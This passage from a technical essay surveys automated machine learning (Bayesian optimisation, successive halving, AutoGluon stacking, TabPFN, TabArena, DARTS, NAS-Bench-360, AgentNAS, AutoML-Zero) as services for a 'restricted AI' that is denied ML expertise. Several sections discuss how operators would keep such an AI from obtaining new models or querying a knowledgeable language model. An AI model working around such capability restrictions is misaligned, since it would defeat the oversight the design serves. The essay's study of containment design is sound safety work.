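$$\mathrm{EI}=\sigma\,\big[u\,\Phi(u)+\varphi(u)\big],\qquad u=\frac{c_{\min}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

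where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of $u$. Suppose that the best solubility model so far has an error of 0.70. A close variant of it has a predicted error of $0.69\pm0.005$, so it will almost certainly be better, and its expected improvement is 0.010. A quite different model has a predicted error of $0.75\pm0.10$. It will probably be worse, but it could be much better, and its expected improvement is 0.020. The search therefore trains the second one first.

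The surrogate model, which predicts how well untried settings will perform, is often a Gaussian process (kriging), with settings in place of map positions. Thornton and colleagues had most success with methods that cope better with settings that act as switches. One of these, SMAC, uses a random forest and measures uncertainty by how much its trees disagree. SMAC also picks every second candidate at random, in case the surrogate is wrong, and drops a candidate as soon as it does worse than the current best on the folds tried so far. On 21 datasets, the combined search often did much better than the usual ways of selecting and tuning a model.

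*Successive halving* saves computation in another way, by stopping bad candidates early. Despite the name, a common version keeps the best third. It starts 81 candidates on a small budget, such as ten trees each, keeps the 27 with the lowest validation error, triples the budget, and repeats:

| Round | Candidates | Units each | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
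| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units. Training all 81 candidates fully would take $81\times81=6{,}561$ units, about 16 times as much. If the program can pause and resume runs, so that the remaining candidates don't start again at each stage, the total falls to 297.

Dropping weak candidates early works well only when early results predict later ones. Suppose each new tree in a boosted-tree model removes a fixed share of the remaining error, 30% in one model and 3% in another. After ten trees, the fast model has removed 97% of its removable error and the slow one only 26%, so a first round that ends there eliminates the slow one. In practice, the slow model often ends up more accurate, because smaller steps fit less of the noise. The usual remedy is to run several tournaments, some of which start fewer candidates with a larger budget each.

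Any search of this kind also makes its winner look better than it is. Suppose all 81 candidates have a true error of 0.70, and chance variation in the validation data moves each score by about 0.02. The best of the 81 will then score about 0.65, and the program would report that number. A good pipeline keeps some compounds out of the search and measures the final error on those.

### Combining the models

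A pipeline that has trained dozens of models can average the predictions of several instead of picking one. If two models each have a typical error of $s$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of their predictions has a typical error of $s\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. For example, averaging two solubility models with errors of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.6 reduces the error to 0.63 without any extra training. The gain is largest when the models are of different types, because their errors are then less correlated.

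AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML program from Amazon, relies on this more than on searching for settings. It works in layers:

1. It trains each model on its menu eight times, leaving out a different fold each time. Every compound then has a prediction from a copy of the model that never saw its measured value.
2. It adds those predictions to the table as new columns. If there are ten models, the table now has 50 input columns instead of 40.
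3. It trains the same kinds of model again on the wider table. This step is called *stacking*. The second layer can learn, for example, that the neural network is more reliable for small molecules and the trees for large ones.
4. It builds a weighted average of the results, starting from nothing and repeatedly adding whichever model lowers the validation error most. A model that it adds three times counts three times.

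The held-out predictions in step 1 are essential. If the second layer were trained on each model's predictions for compounds that model had trained on, it would give the most weight to whichever model had memorised the most answers. With ten models, eight folds and two layers, AutoGluon trains 160 models for one request.

The AI sees almost none of this. Its whole request could be two lines of code:

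```
predictor = TabularPredictor(label="solubility").fit(table, presets="best_quality", time_limit=14400)
predictions = predictor.predict(new_compounds)
```

The AI supplies the table, the name of the column to predict, a preference for quality over speed, and a four-hour limit. It gets back a reusable predictor, a validation score, and a predicted solubility for each new compound. It can also request a list of the models' names and scores, though a cautious operator might remove that option.

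### Prediction without training

A newer kind of tool does without the training as well. A *prior-fitted network* is a neural network that its makers train once, on millions of artificial tables, to fill in missing answers. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the company describes how it makes the tables. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, fills the starting points with random numbers, and computes every other quantity from its causes by a randomly chosen formula. It then picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the answer. During training, the network sees some rows complete and others with the answer hidden, and its parameters $\theta$ change to minimise

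$$\mathbb E_{D\sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(y^{*}\mid x^{*},D_{\text{visible}})\big],$$

where $D$ is an artificial table from the generator $p$, $x^*$ is a row with its answer hidden, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the true answer $y^*$. The best possible network for this task weighs every rule that could have produced the visible rows by how well it fits them, and averages the predictions. If the generator made nothing but ore fields with an average grade of 2 and the correlation $e^{-d/100}$, a well-trained network given the two boreholes from the kriging example would arrive at the same 3.6 grams per tonne. With a generator that makes many kinds of table, one network can approximate good predictions for all of them.

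The network's parameters stay fixed after training. The AI sends its 5,000 measured compounds and a batch of new ones, and the network processes them together. It condenses each row into a list of numbers, compares each new compound with the measured ones, and predicts a range of likely solubilities with a probability for each. The software repeats this eight times with the table shuffled and averages the results. Prior Labs timed a single pass over a million rows at about 107 seconds on one high-end chip, so 5,000 rows should take very little time. To compute a validation score, the service hides some of the measured compounds and compares its predictions for them with the measurements.

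| | Pipeline such as AutoGluon | Prior-fitted network such as TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| The AI supplies | the table, the column to predict, a time limit | the table, the column to predict, the new compounds |
| The service | trains and combines dozens or hundreds of models | runs one finished network on the table |
| The AI gets back | a trained predictor, a score, predictions | predictions with their uncertainty |
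| Time for 5,000 rows | up to the limit, often hours | seconds to minutes |

This fits the proposal better than any other tool for tables. The AI has no training run to steer or settings to experiment with, and it never receives a new model. The machine learning expertise went into the generator, which people wrote beforehand. The interface is also narrow, since TabPFN-3 can choose among at most 160 possible answers, while a language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands. The software has an optional feature that converts its predictions for a table into a separate small network or set of trees. The operator would have to switch this off, because it would give the AI a new model.

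The uncertainties are also useful for science, because a chemist with money for 50 experiments wants to know which predictions are unreliable. Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3 can extrapolate, unlike most tree-based models. A random forest averages the values it has seen, so it cannot predict a solubility above the highest in its training data. This is a serious handicap when the goal is to find a more soluble compound. The company supports its claim with a simple example, which is weaker evidence than a benchmark.

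### The TabArena results

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up the standard benchmark, *TabArena*, as a permanent leaderboard. They kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier studies, removing duplicates, artificial data, data from images and other sources that aren't really tables, and tasks that nobody would want to solve. According to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the 51 tables range from 748 to 150,000 rows and cover ten domains, including healthcare and the natural sciences.

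Each method gets an *Elo* score, as chess players do. Each dataset counts as a match between two methods, and the one with the lower error wins. A method rated $\Delta$ points above another has an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$, which is 64% for a 100-point gap and 91% for a 400-point gap. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000 by definition.

In June 2025, combinations of many kinds of model led Erickson and colleagues' benchmark overall. A simulated combination of every model in the benchmark beat all the individual models and AutoGluon, which was included with four hours per dataset to represent what a practitioner could easily achieve. Combining different settings of one model also changed the order of the individual models. The top three individual models all did this, and they would have ranked below CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, if they had used only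 their single best setting. TabPFN's second version could handle at most 10,000 rows, but on the 33 datasets within its limits it beat AutoGluon after some tuning.

The ranking was still similar in early 2026. Mindful Modeler's newsletter article *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* reported that TabPFN was the best single model and that only the most compute-intensive version of AutoGluon, which combines many models, ranked higher.

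Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 in May and reports that, without any tuning, it beat that version of AutoGluon in 56% of comparisons, which is close to a tie. A "Thinking" mode, which uses more computation per request, scored more than 100 Elo points above AutoGluon in less than a tenth of the time. The company claims that the successor released in September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks first among 89 methods, 130 points ahead of a newer AutoGluon. All these results are the developer's claims about its own products, and outsiders can't check how the Thinking mode works because it is a trade secret.

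Tables from rival developers, who have no reason to favor TabPFN-3, support the main claim, though. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives TabPFN-3 1,729 points and LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, 1,483 after tuning and combining models. That gap implies that TabPFN-3 wins about 80% of the time, the same figure Prior Labs gave for its comparison with boosted trees.

The benchmark's own independence is less clear. Frank Hutter, a co-author of *Auto-WEKA*, is also an author of TabArena and TabPFN and is affiliated with Prior Labs. Mindful Modeler saw no sign of anything improper but would have preferred an outside evaluator. Other TabArena authors develop AutoGluon and competing models, which probably limits how far the benchmark could favour any one of them. Dozens of developers also now test their models on the same 51 public tables and publish the version that does best, so some of the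 recent gains will reflect luck on those tables, as in the search with 81 candidates.

A high Elo score can also come from very small gains, since it depends on which model wins and not by how much. One TabArena dataset, Bioresponse, resembles the solubility problem in that the task is to predict from calculated descriptors whether a molecule triggers a biological response. TabPFN-3 ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one 87.7% of the time, according to *FTFM* (2026), and TabFM, a Google Research model, does so 88.6% of the time. TabFM is 154 Elo points ahead of TabPFN-3 in *Thinking in Depth*, but a chemist would hardly notice the difference on this dataset.

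These comparisons are all between automated tools and other standard models for tables, so they don't show that the tools match a specialist. Erickson and colleagues did no *feature engineering* (calculating better columns), which they say could raise accuracy and change the ranking. An expert in solubility would spend much of her time on this, and she might also replace the descriptors with a network that takes the molecule's structure directly. A restricted AI that knows chemistry well could use that knowledge to design better descriptors itself. To use a structure-based network, it would need a different service, which could either supply a pretrained model or run an architecture search.

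### Grouped data and large data

TabArena includes only datasets where new rows are assumed to come from the same pool as the old ones, an assumption statisticians call IID ("independent and identically distributed"). *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they don't. It uses 142 datasets, chosen from 1,128, with up to a million training rows. Some of the tasks are *grouped*, meaning the test rows come from a hospital, country or customer that does not appear in the training data. Others are *temporal*, with test rows from a later date.

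Single-pass networks were clearly best, or tied with the best alternative, on 70% of the datasets. They did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned trees and conventional neural networks beat them on larger tables and on grouped data. They also seemed weak on temporal data and on tables with many columns, but mostly because those tables tend to be large. Once Purucker and colleagues had accounted for the other properties, only having more than 100,000 rows and having groups predicted a poor result. Purucker, Hutter and two co-authors work with Prior Labs, so the unfavourable results ran against their interests.

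For the restricted AI, 5,000 rows is a comfortable size, but the grouping makes evaluation difficult. If the 200,000 untested compounds belong to the same chemical families as the measured ones, a random split gives an accurate score. If the AI wants predictions for a new family, each test fold must consist of whole families left out of training. Otherwise, near-copies of the test compounds in the training data would inflate the score. The choice of split also affects which model scores best. Purucker and colleagues ranked methods on two grouped datasets using both random and proper grouped splits, and the rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order.

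Neither kind of service can determine from the table how to split the data, because the right split depends on how the AI plans to use the predictions. So even the simplest tool leaves the AI with one decision that experts get wrong. But the AI knows which compounds belong to the same family, and the service could prompt it to say whether the new compounds come from families already in the table.

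Newer models have narrowed these gaps. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best tuned models on grouped and temporal data up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned networks remain ahead when larger tables are included. The company adjusted its table generator towards grouped data, among other changes, and gave the model a group-identifier column that the original test procedure removes on some datasets. The improvement may well be real, but the company was working on weaknesses that a public benchmark had just exposed.

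### Keeping the service up to date

According to its developers, TabPFN-3 was the best single model on TabArena in May 2026. On 31 October, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, ranked their own model 11th of 99 methods, with 1,676 Elo points. TabPFN-3 had 1,626, so it had dropped out of the top eleven in less than six months without getting any worse. Its score differs from the 1,729 in *Thinking in Depth* because Elo depends on which opponents are in the pool, so only gaps within one table are meaningful. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) then claimed first place for a family of NVIDIA models, with every tuned tree and conventional network more than 300 points behind. A 300-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 85%.

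A service that its operators never updated would therefore fall quickly in rank. A pipeline of tuned trees that was competitive in June 2025 would now lose to the leading models on most tables. The loss in accuracy would often be small, as on Bioresponse, and a chemist screening 200,000 compounds could usually accept it. The loss would be larger on tasks the old service could not do at all. In 2025, for example, TabPFN could handle at most 10,000 rows.

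The restricted AI cannot fix this itself, because deciding whether a new model is better takes the knowledge its developers withheld, so people have to do the updating. For prior-fitted networks this is fairly easy, since the operators replace one finished network with another and the AI's requests stay the same. Most of the work is done by the teams that improve the generators of artificial training tables. Cheng and colleagues gained 228 Elo points on numerical predictions by changing only these tables, and their model took roughly 3,000 hours to train on a single chip, which a university group could afford.

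Licences may limit the choice more than cost does. Anyone can use TabPFN-3.5 for research, but without a paid licence a company may not use its outputs even to inform internal commercial decisions, so a drug maker's restricted AI would need a contract with Prior Labs. The same licence forbids commercial use of anything derived from the model. Mindful Modeler instead recommended the fully open TabICLv2, which was close to the top in early 2026. It has since fallen further behind. Cheng and colleagues, who built their own model on it, list it at 1,561 points, 115 below theirs.

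## Automated search for neural network designs

Tables are an easy case for premise 2 because the order of the columns carries no information. In a photograph, a strand of DNA or a map of underground pressure, much of the information lies in how the values are arranged, and a network's architecture determines which arrangements it can detect. A restricted AI with such data needs a service that chooses the architecture as well as the settings, and architecture search automates the choice of architecture.

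Most searches start from the *convolution*, an operation that slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the data. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results, so each output of a 3×3 kernel depends on nine neighbouring values. A *dilated* convolution leaves gaps between the weights. A kernel of size $k$ with spacing $d$ covers a width of $(k-1)d+1$, so a 3×3 kernel with a spacing of 2 covers a 5×5 area. A human designer chooses the kernels, the number of layers and the connections between them mostly by experience and trial and error.

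### Search space, search method and scoring

An architecture search program needs a set of designs to choose from, a rule for what to try next, and a way of scoring each attempt. The set of designs is called the search space, and the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) notes that it defines what a search could discover in principle. The rule can be as simple as picking at random. An evolutionary search instead keeps a population of designs, copies a good one with a random change, and discards the oldest.

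Scoring the candidate designs takes the most compute. The reliable method is to train each design fully and measure its validation error. One evolutionary search that did something close to this took 3,150 GPU days on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. (A GPU is the type of chip that most networks train on.) Faster programs train each candidate only briefly or let all candidates share one set of parameters. A few skip training and score each candidate by the mathematical properties of the untrained network.

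### DARTS step by step

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut the search to about four GPU days. Its program designs a *cell*, a small block of operations, and builds the network by stacking copies of it. Each cell has two inputs, four intermediate points and one output. Each intermediate point can receive data from both inputs and every earlier intermediate point, which makes 14 possible connections. For each connection, the program picks one of eight operations. Four are convolutions with 3×3 or 5×5 kernels, dilated or not. Two are pooling operations, which take the largest value or the average in a 3×3 window. Of the last two, one passes the data on unchanged and the other blocks it.

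A choice among eight options has no gradient. DARTS gets round this by putting all eight operations on every connection at once and blending their outputs:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal O}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x).$$

Here $\mathcal O$ is the menu of operations, $x$ is the data arriving on the connection, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for operation $o$. The fraction turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only three operations and scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, the weights would be 60%, 27% and 13%. A small change in a score now makes a small change in the output, so backpropagation can supply a gradient for the design as well as for the parameters. The search then runs as follows:

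1. Set all the scores to zero, which gives each operation a weight of one eighth, and split the training data into two halves.
2. Adjust the scores a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the second half, the validation half.
3. Adjust the network's ordinary parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the first half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 passes through the data.
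5. Replace each blend with its strongest operation, ignoring the one that blocks the data, and keep only the two strongest connections into each intermediate point.
6. Stack 20 of the finished cells, throw away the old parameters, and train the new network from scratch.

Written as a formula, the goal is

$$\min_\alpha\ \mathcal L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

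Doing this exactly would require training the parameters $w$ to completion before every change to the scores, so DARTS instead approximates the trained parameters with a single training step.

With the split in step 1, the final network that Liu and colleagues produced misclassified 2.76% of test images. When they instead adjusted scores and parameters together on all the data, the error was 3.56%, worse than the 3.29% they got by choosing a cell at random from a small sample. They suspect that the scores overfitted, as hyperparameters do when no data is held back. The best evolutionary design had an error of 2.55% but took hundreds of times as much computation.

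The method has a weakness in step 5. The program optimises a blend of operations but outputs a network without the blend, and the best blend may not contain the best single design.

### The search space as stored expertise

Each cell in the DARTS search space has four intermediate points with two incoming connections each, and these connections can be chosen in $1\times3\times6\times10=180$ ways. Each of the eight connections can carry any of seven operations, so there are $180\times7^8\approx10^9$ possible cells. DARTS designs two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image, which gives about $(10^9)^2=10^{18}$ possible networks. All of them are stacks of small convolutions and pooling steps. None contains a Fourier transform, for example, so searching this space for longer would not find one.

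The DARTS search space is limited to networks built from repeated cells because people had already found that such networks work. *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (2025) traces cell-based search to the observation that the best hand-made networks repeated one block many times. The random baseline in the DARTS experiments suggests how much this knowledge helped. Liu and colleagues drew 24 designs at random from the $10^{18}$ in the space, trained each briefly and kept the best, whose error was only about half a percentage point above that of the full method. So small a sample would be unlikely to include a good design if good designs were rare, which suggests that people had done most of the design work before the search began.

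Neumann (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Universal Neural Architecture Space*. He credits architecture search with tuning existing designs and speeding them up on small devices, but knows of no case where it produced a new kind of network that clearly beat the popular hand-made ones. He has an interest in saying so, since he proposes a wider search space.

For a restricted AI, the service's makers therefore supply the machine learning expertise through the menu, and the AI can't obtain anything they left off it. Whether that is good enough depends on how closely the AI's problems resemble those the makers had in mind.

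### NAS-Bench-360

In *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) tested this on problems far from ordinary photographs. Their ten tasks had between about 1,100 and a million examples and included heart recordings, DNA sequences, satellite measurements and sounds. Some tasks require one answer per example, and others require a whole map of answers. Every method had to run on a single chip, and the scores are averages over three runs. For each task they also included an expert network, designed by specialists for that kind of problem, and a Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network for images.

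Three of the tasks bear directly on scientific work:

| Task | Error measure | Wide ResNet, untuned | DARTS | Expert network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow through rock | error relative to the size of the true answer | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Cosmic rays in telescope images | chance of ranking a clean pixel above a hit one | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.127 |
| Distances between protein residues | average error on close pairs | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 |

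DARTS, with a newer search rule, was the best of the search methods in the main comparison on all three tasks. On fluid flow, it cut the error by almost two thirds compared with the standard network, but the expert network's error was three times lower still. Tuning the training settings of the Wide ResNet with the same computing budget hardly helped, which suggests that the architecture was the problem. The search gained very little on cosmic rays but beat the expert network on protein distances. Part of the shortfall on fluid flow came from the search method, since in a separate test TE-NAS, which scores networks without training them, found a design in the same search space with an error of 0.012.

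Over all ten tasks, the expert network came first on five, some form of search on four, and the untuned Wide ResNet on one. Some of the search results were very bad, which the averages do not show. On recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, DARTS had an error of 17.7% and the untuned network 6.8%. On sound classification, DARTS scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, while a random search in a different space scored 0.60. A caller without ML knowledge would have no reason to suspect a problem. The service's makers could guard against this by always training a standard network alongside the search and returning whichever network has the lower validation error.

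However, they could not replace the search with one good cell. Tu and colleagues trained all 15,625 designs in a small search space on the fluid and gesture tasks. Designs that rank high on one set of photographs tend to rank high on others, but the ranking on photographs was unrelated to the ranking on either scientific task.

### Why the expert won on fluid flow

The fluid task is based on Darcy's equation, which describes a liquid seeping through porous rock:

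$$-\nabla\cdot\big(a(x)\nabla u(x)\big)=f(x).$$

At each point $x$, $a$ is how easily the rock lets liquid through, $u$ is the pressure and $f$ is the rate at which liquid enters. The network must predict the map of $u$ from a map of $a$. This is hard because the pressure at one point depends on the rock everywhere, since even a blocked channel on the far side of the field diverts the flow. The widest convolution DARTS can choose spans nine grid points, so information about a distant blockage travels only a few grid points per layer.

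The expert network for this task is the Fourier Neural Operator. Each of its layers computes

$$v\ \mapsto\ \sigma\big(Wv+\mathcal F^{-1}(R\cdot\mathcal F v)\big),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the map $v$ as a sum of waves. The layer multiplies the strength of each long wave by learned weights $R$, turns the waves back into a map, adds an ordinary local term $Wv$ and applies a nonlinear step $\sigma$. Each wave extends over the whole map, so a single layer lets every point influence every other.

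Waves also suit the equation itself. In a one-dimensional strip of uniform rock, the equation is $-a\,u''=f$. If liquid enters in the pattern $f=\sin(kx)$, the pressure is $u=\sin(kx)/(ak^2)$, because differentiating a sine twice multiplies it by $-k^2$. Splitting any other pattern into waves and dividing each by $ak^2$ gives its solution, and a Fourier layer with $R=1/(ak^2)$ does this exactly. The solution is less simple when the rock varies, but *On universal approximation and error bounds for Fourier Neural Operators* (2021) shows that a suitable stack of these layers can approximate pseudo-spectral solvers, the classical programs that solve such equations with waves. In the original experiments in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020), the network's error on Darcy flow was almost ten times lower than that of the other methods tested.

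Pseudo-spectral methods, which represent a solution as a sum of waves, are standard in computational physics, so a restricted AI would know them. It might well guess that this problem calls for such a method, but it could not act on that guess through a service limited to the DARTS set of operations.

### What has followed

Three of Tu's co-authors soon closed the fluid-flow gap without any Fourier layers. Shen, Khodak and Talwalkar (2022), in *Efficient Architecture Search for Diverse Tasks*, kept the Wide ResNet's layout fixed and searched only over the kernels. For image-like data, their program DASH offers each layer four kernel sizes, up to 9, and four spacings, up to 15. DASH blends the 16 options as DARTS does, but it exploits the fact that convolution is linear:

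$$\sum_{k,d}\alpha_{k,d}\,\mathrm{Conv}(w_{k,d})(x)=\mathrm{Conv}\Big(\sum_{k,d}\alpha_{k,d}\,w_{k,d}\Big)(x).$$

Adding up the kernels first replaces the 16 convolutions DARTS would compute with one. This and two other shortcuts made the search about ten times faster.

On fluid flow, DASH reached an error of 0.0079, about the same as the expert network's 0.008, while a version restricted to small kernels reached 0.016. One of the winning designs uses kernels of size 7 with a spacing of 15, which cover 91 grid points, so the wide kernels served the same purpose as the Fourier layers in the expert network. Shen and colleagues claim to have beaten the expert networks on seven of the ten tasks, but their results show only six wins for DASH itself. The seventh apparently belongs to the small-kernel version. DASH was well behind the expert network on cosmic rays (0.19 against 0.13). On photographs,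 it did slightly worse than the plain Wide ResNet, which is in its search space, so the search can miss a better design that it could have chosen.

The approach has worked better than its modest goals would suggest. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) used the same kind of kernel search to build networks for genomics and satellite imaging that competed strongly with large pretrained models from those fields. The search also picked similar kernels each time for the same task and different ones for different tasks, which suggests that it responds to the data.

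Other researchers have widened the search space. The best-known attempt, einspace (2024), uses a grammar (a set of rules for assembling networks from elementary operations) that can express many layouts no person has tried. Its results are uneven, as the table below shows. On cosmic rays its error was 0.730, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, most likely because a design that looked good in validation failed on the test data.

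The strongest recent result comes from *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026). In its program, AgentNAS, a language model proposes complete networks and uses their scores to propose more, for up to 160 attempts. The model then divides the best network into slots and writes up to eight interchangeable parts for each, so human experts no longer write the search space. An ordinary evolutionary search then tries combinations of the parts.

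| Method | What the search can change | Fluid flow | Cosmic rays | Protein distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | nothing | 0.073 | 0.245 | 3.84 |
| DARTS | operations inside a repeated cell | 0.026 | 0.229 | **2.94** |
| DASH | kernel size and spacing in each layer | 0.0079 | 0.19 | 3.30 |
| einspace, starting from a Wide ResNet | the whole layout, from elementary operations | 0.014 | 0.730 | 4.38 |
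| AgentNAS | whatever the language model writes | **0.006** | **0.051** | 3.27 |
| Expert network | designed by hand | 0.008 | 0.127 | 3.35 |

On each of the three tasks, some search method now equals or beats the benchmark's expert, though no single method is best on all of them and DARTS still leads on protein distances. The evidence for AgentNAS is weaker than it looks in the table, because most of its figures come from a single run. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, and the average on fluid flow was 0.0066, still slightly better than the expert's score. They took the competing scores from earlier publications, where training was often shorter. Tu and colleagues chose the benchmark's experts in 2021, and specialists have made progress since then.

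AgentNAS probably won on fluid flow because its language model already contained the relevant knowledge. Jeong and colleagues examined the designs that three versions of Anthropic's Claude produced for this task, and all three had chosen a Fourier Neural Operator before the evolutionary search began. The evolutionary step then added nothing in the main experiment, because every alternative the model had written for the Fourier layers mixed the data in the same way. When a different model included a lighter kind of Fourier layer among the alternatives, the search picked it and the result improved. The language model contains far more expertise than the DARTS menu, but the search is still limited to designs the model can supply. Unlike a fixed program for choosing kernels, a service like this would also contain the withheld ML knowledge, so an operator would have to prevent the restricted AI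 from asking it questions.

### AlphaFold 2 as the limit case

The protein result makes automated search look better than it should. The DARTS network beat an expert network at estimating distances between residues, the links in a protein's chain, but by then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a network that predicted the whole three-dimensional structure. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of the typical protein to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's typical error was nearly three times as large.

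John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described the design in *Nature* in 2021. Several of its parts exist only because of what the problem is:

- *Triangle updates.* If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. A network that handles each pair separately can easily break this rule. AlphaFold 2 keeps a list of numbers $z_{ij}$ for every pair of residues and updates it from every possible third residue, roughly by $z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+g_{ij}\odot W\sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}$. Here $a$ and $b$ are computed from $z$, and $g$ controls how much of the update gets through.
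- *Invariant point attention.* Attention is an operation in which each element gathers information from all the others, with weights that depend on the data. This version also uses the residues' positions in space, and its result stays the same if the whole protein turns or moves.
- *Recycling.* The network feeds its own prediction back in as an input and refines it several times.

The loss is also specific to proteins, since it measures errors relative to each residue's position and orientation. The team also trained the network on its own confident predictions for proteins of unknown structure.

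Jumper and colleagues reported *ablations*, experiments that remove one component, retrain the network and measure the change in accuracy. Most single removals reduced accuracy modestly. Removing the special attention alone had little effect, but removing it together with recycling reduced accuracy far more than removing either alone. Replacing the triangle updates and some related features with a more ordinary form of attention also clearly reduced accuracy, as did preventing errors in the final structure from being used to correct the earlier layers. No single component explains the result, and the components can partly substitute for one another. A search that found only some of them might therefore have achieved part of the improvement.

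But no search space published by 2020 seems to have contained AlphaFold's triangle update or its attention over positions in space. DARTS and similar methods treat a table of residue pairs as an image, in which neighbouring cells are related. The triangle update has to combine the entries for (i, k) and (j, k), which may be at opposite ends of that image. Some searches of the time included attention, but it was designed for sentences and did not represent position in space. Recycling, the loss and the extra training data were outside the scope of architecture search, which took the training procedure as given. A restricted AI can use AlphaFold as a finished tool, but no request to an automated machine learning service from 2019 would have produced anything comparable, however well the AI understood protein geometry.

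### AutoML-Zero and the widest space

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to remove human expertise from the search space. They searched short programs made from 65 mathematical operations, chosen because pupils typically learn them by the end of high school. The operations include no layers, gradients or other derivatives. Each program has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction and one that runs after the program receives the right answer. A program learns if the third part happens to change the memory in a way that improves the next prediction.

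An evolutionary search begins with empty programs. It picks a handful at random, copies the most accurate one, and inserts, deletes or alters an instruction in the copy. Good programs are rare even for simple problems. In a test on fitting a straight-line relationship, with only the necessary operations allowed and the program's length fixed, about one random program in $10^7$ matched the ordinary method. Evolution did about five times better than random picking on this problem, and its advantage was larger on harder problems.

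In one experiment, the search rediscovered backpropagation. It produced a two-layer neural network and correct instructions for adjusting both layers, including the backward pass through the nonlinear step. Real and colleagues had made the task easier by allowing only the operations such a network needs and by generating the data with networks of the same kind.

They then let the search use nearly all the operations and gave it the task of telling apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. During a run, the best programs acquired, one after another, several techniques that researchers had already published. They rescaled gradients to a standard length, multiplied inputs together, added noise to the data, and combined the parameters from every training step for the final predictions. The best program classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network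 tuned with the same total computation.

The AutoML-Zero experiments used 10,000 processor cores, and runs generally took five days, which is 50,000 core-days, or 137 years on a single core. At the reported speed of at least 2,000 programs per second on each core, a run of that size tests nearly ten trillion programs. The result was still far behind ordinary practice. Two years earlier, DARTS had reached over 97% on all ten classes, which is harder than choosing between two, though it had more images to learn from. AutoML-Zero could not express a convolution, and it had no loops, so the search had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. Its operations did include multiplying two matrices, which is what AlphaFold 2's triangle update amounts to when each pair has only one number. But a search that needs trillions of attempts to find a two-layer network has no realistic chance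 of building 48 blocks around that operation.

The experiment is also relevant to premise 1 because a process with no knowledge discovered backpropagation starting from arithmetic, given enough computation and a well-chosen problem.

### The trade-off between narrow and wide spaces

A narrow search space makes the service predictable. A network that DASH designed for fluid flow has 13 convolutional layers with 16 options each, so there are about $4.5\times10^{15}$ possible designs, all convolutional networks with the same layout. The operators know before any request what kind of model will come back, roughly what it will cost to train, and what it can't do, such as keep a protein's distances consistent. A narrow space isn't always harmless, though. Liu and colleagues used the DARTS procedure with a different set of options to design a small language model that matched the best hand-made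 one on its benchmark at the time.

A wide search space can contain better designs, but finding them takes expertise. On CIFARTile, an image task with four possible answers, guessing would give an error of 75%. Jeong and colleagues cite an error of 69% for 1,000 random draws from einspace, while random search in the space their language model had written reached 11% with 160 draws. In the widest spaces, a language model now supplies the expertise, so the service is no longer a fixed pipeline. Its output depends on which model its makers choose, and operators can't list in advance what it might return. Two of the five models that Jeong and colleagues tested, both weaker ones, sometimes wrote defective or unusable search spaces.

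Even researchers who want wide search spaces for their own sake end up adding human designs to them. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) extends einspace to networks that process sequences step by step. To keep training fast, the researchers added two ready-made memory operations, one of which is the entire central mechanism of Mamba, a hand-designed network. They acknowledge that this breaks with the principle of building everything from elementary parts, and their results still vary considerably between searches. *ONNX-Net* (2025), which pools networks from many earlier search spaces, describes a search space containing every good network as ideal but infeasible.

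A service for a restricted AI could deliberately take the same route. People would keep the search space fixed and narrow, and extend it one field at a time, with Fourier layers for fluids and triangle updates for proteins. The AI could ask for an extension in scientific terms, for example by explaining that the pressure at one point depends on the rock everywhere, and an engineer would decide which operation to add. The AI would sometimes have to wait for an engineer, which the service was supposed to prevent, but only once for each new kind of problem instead of for every model. This approach works best in fields where somebody has already invented the right operation. For a problem like protein folding in 2019, the engineer would have had to invent it first.

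## Curated libraries of pretrained scientific models

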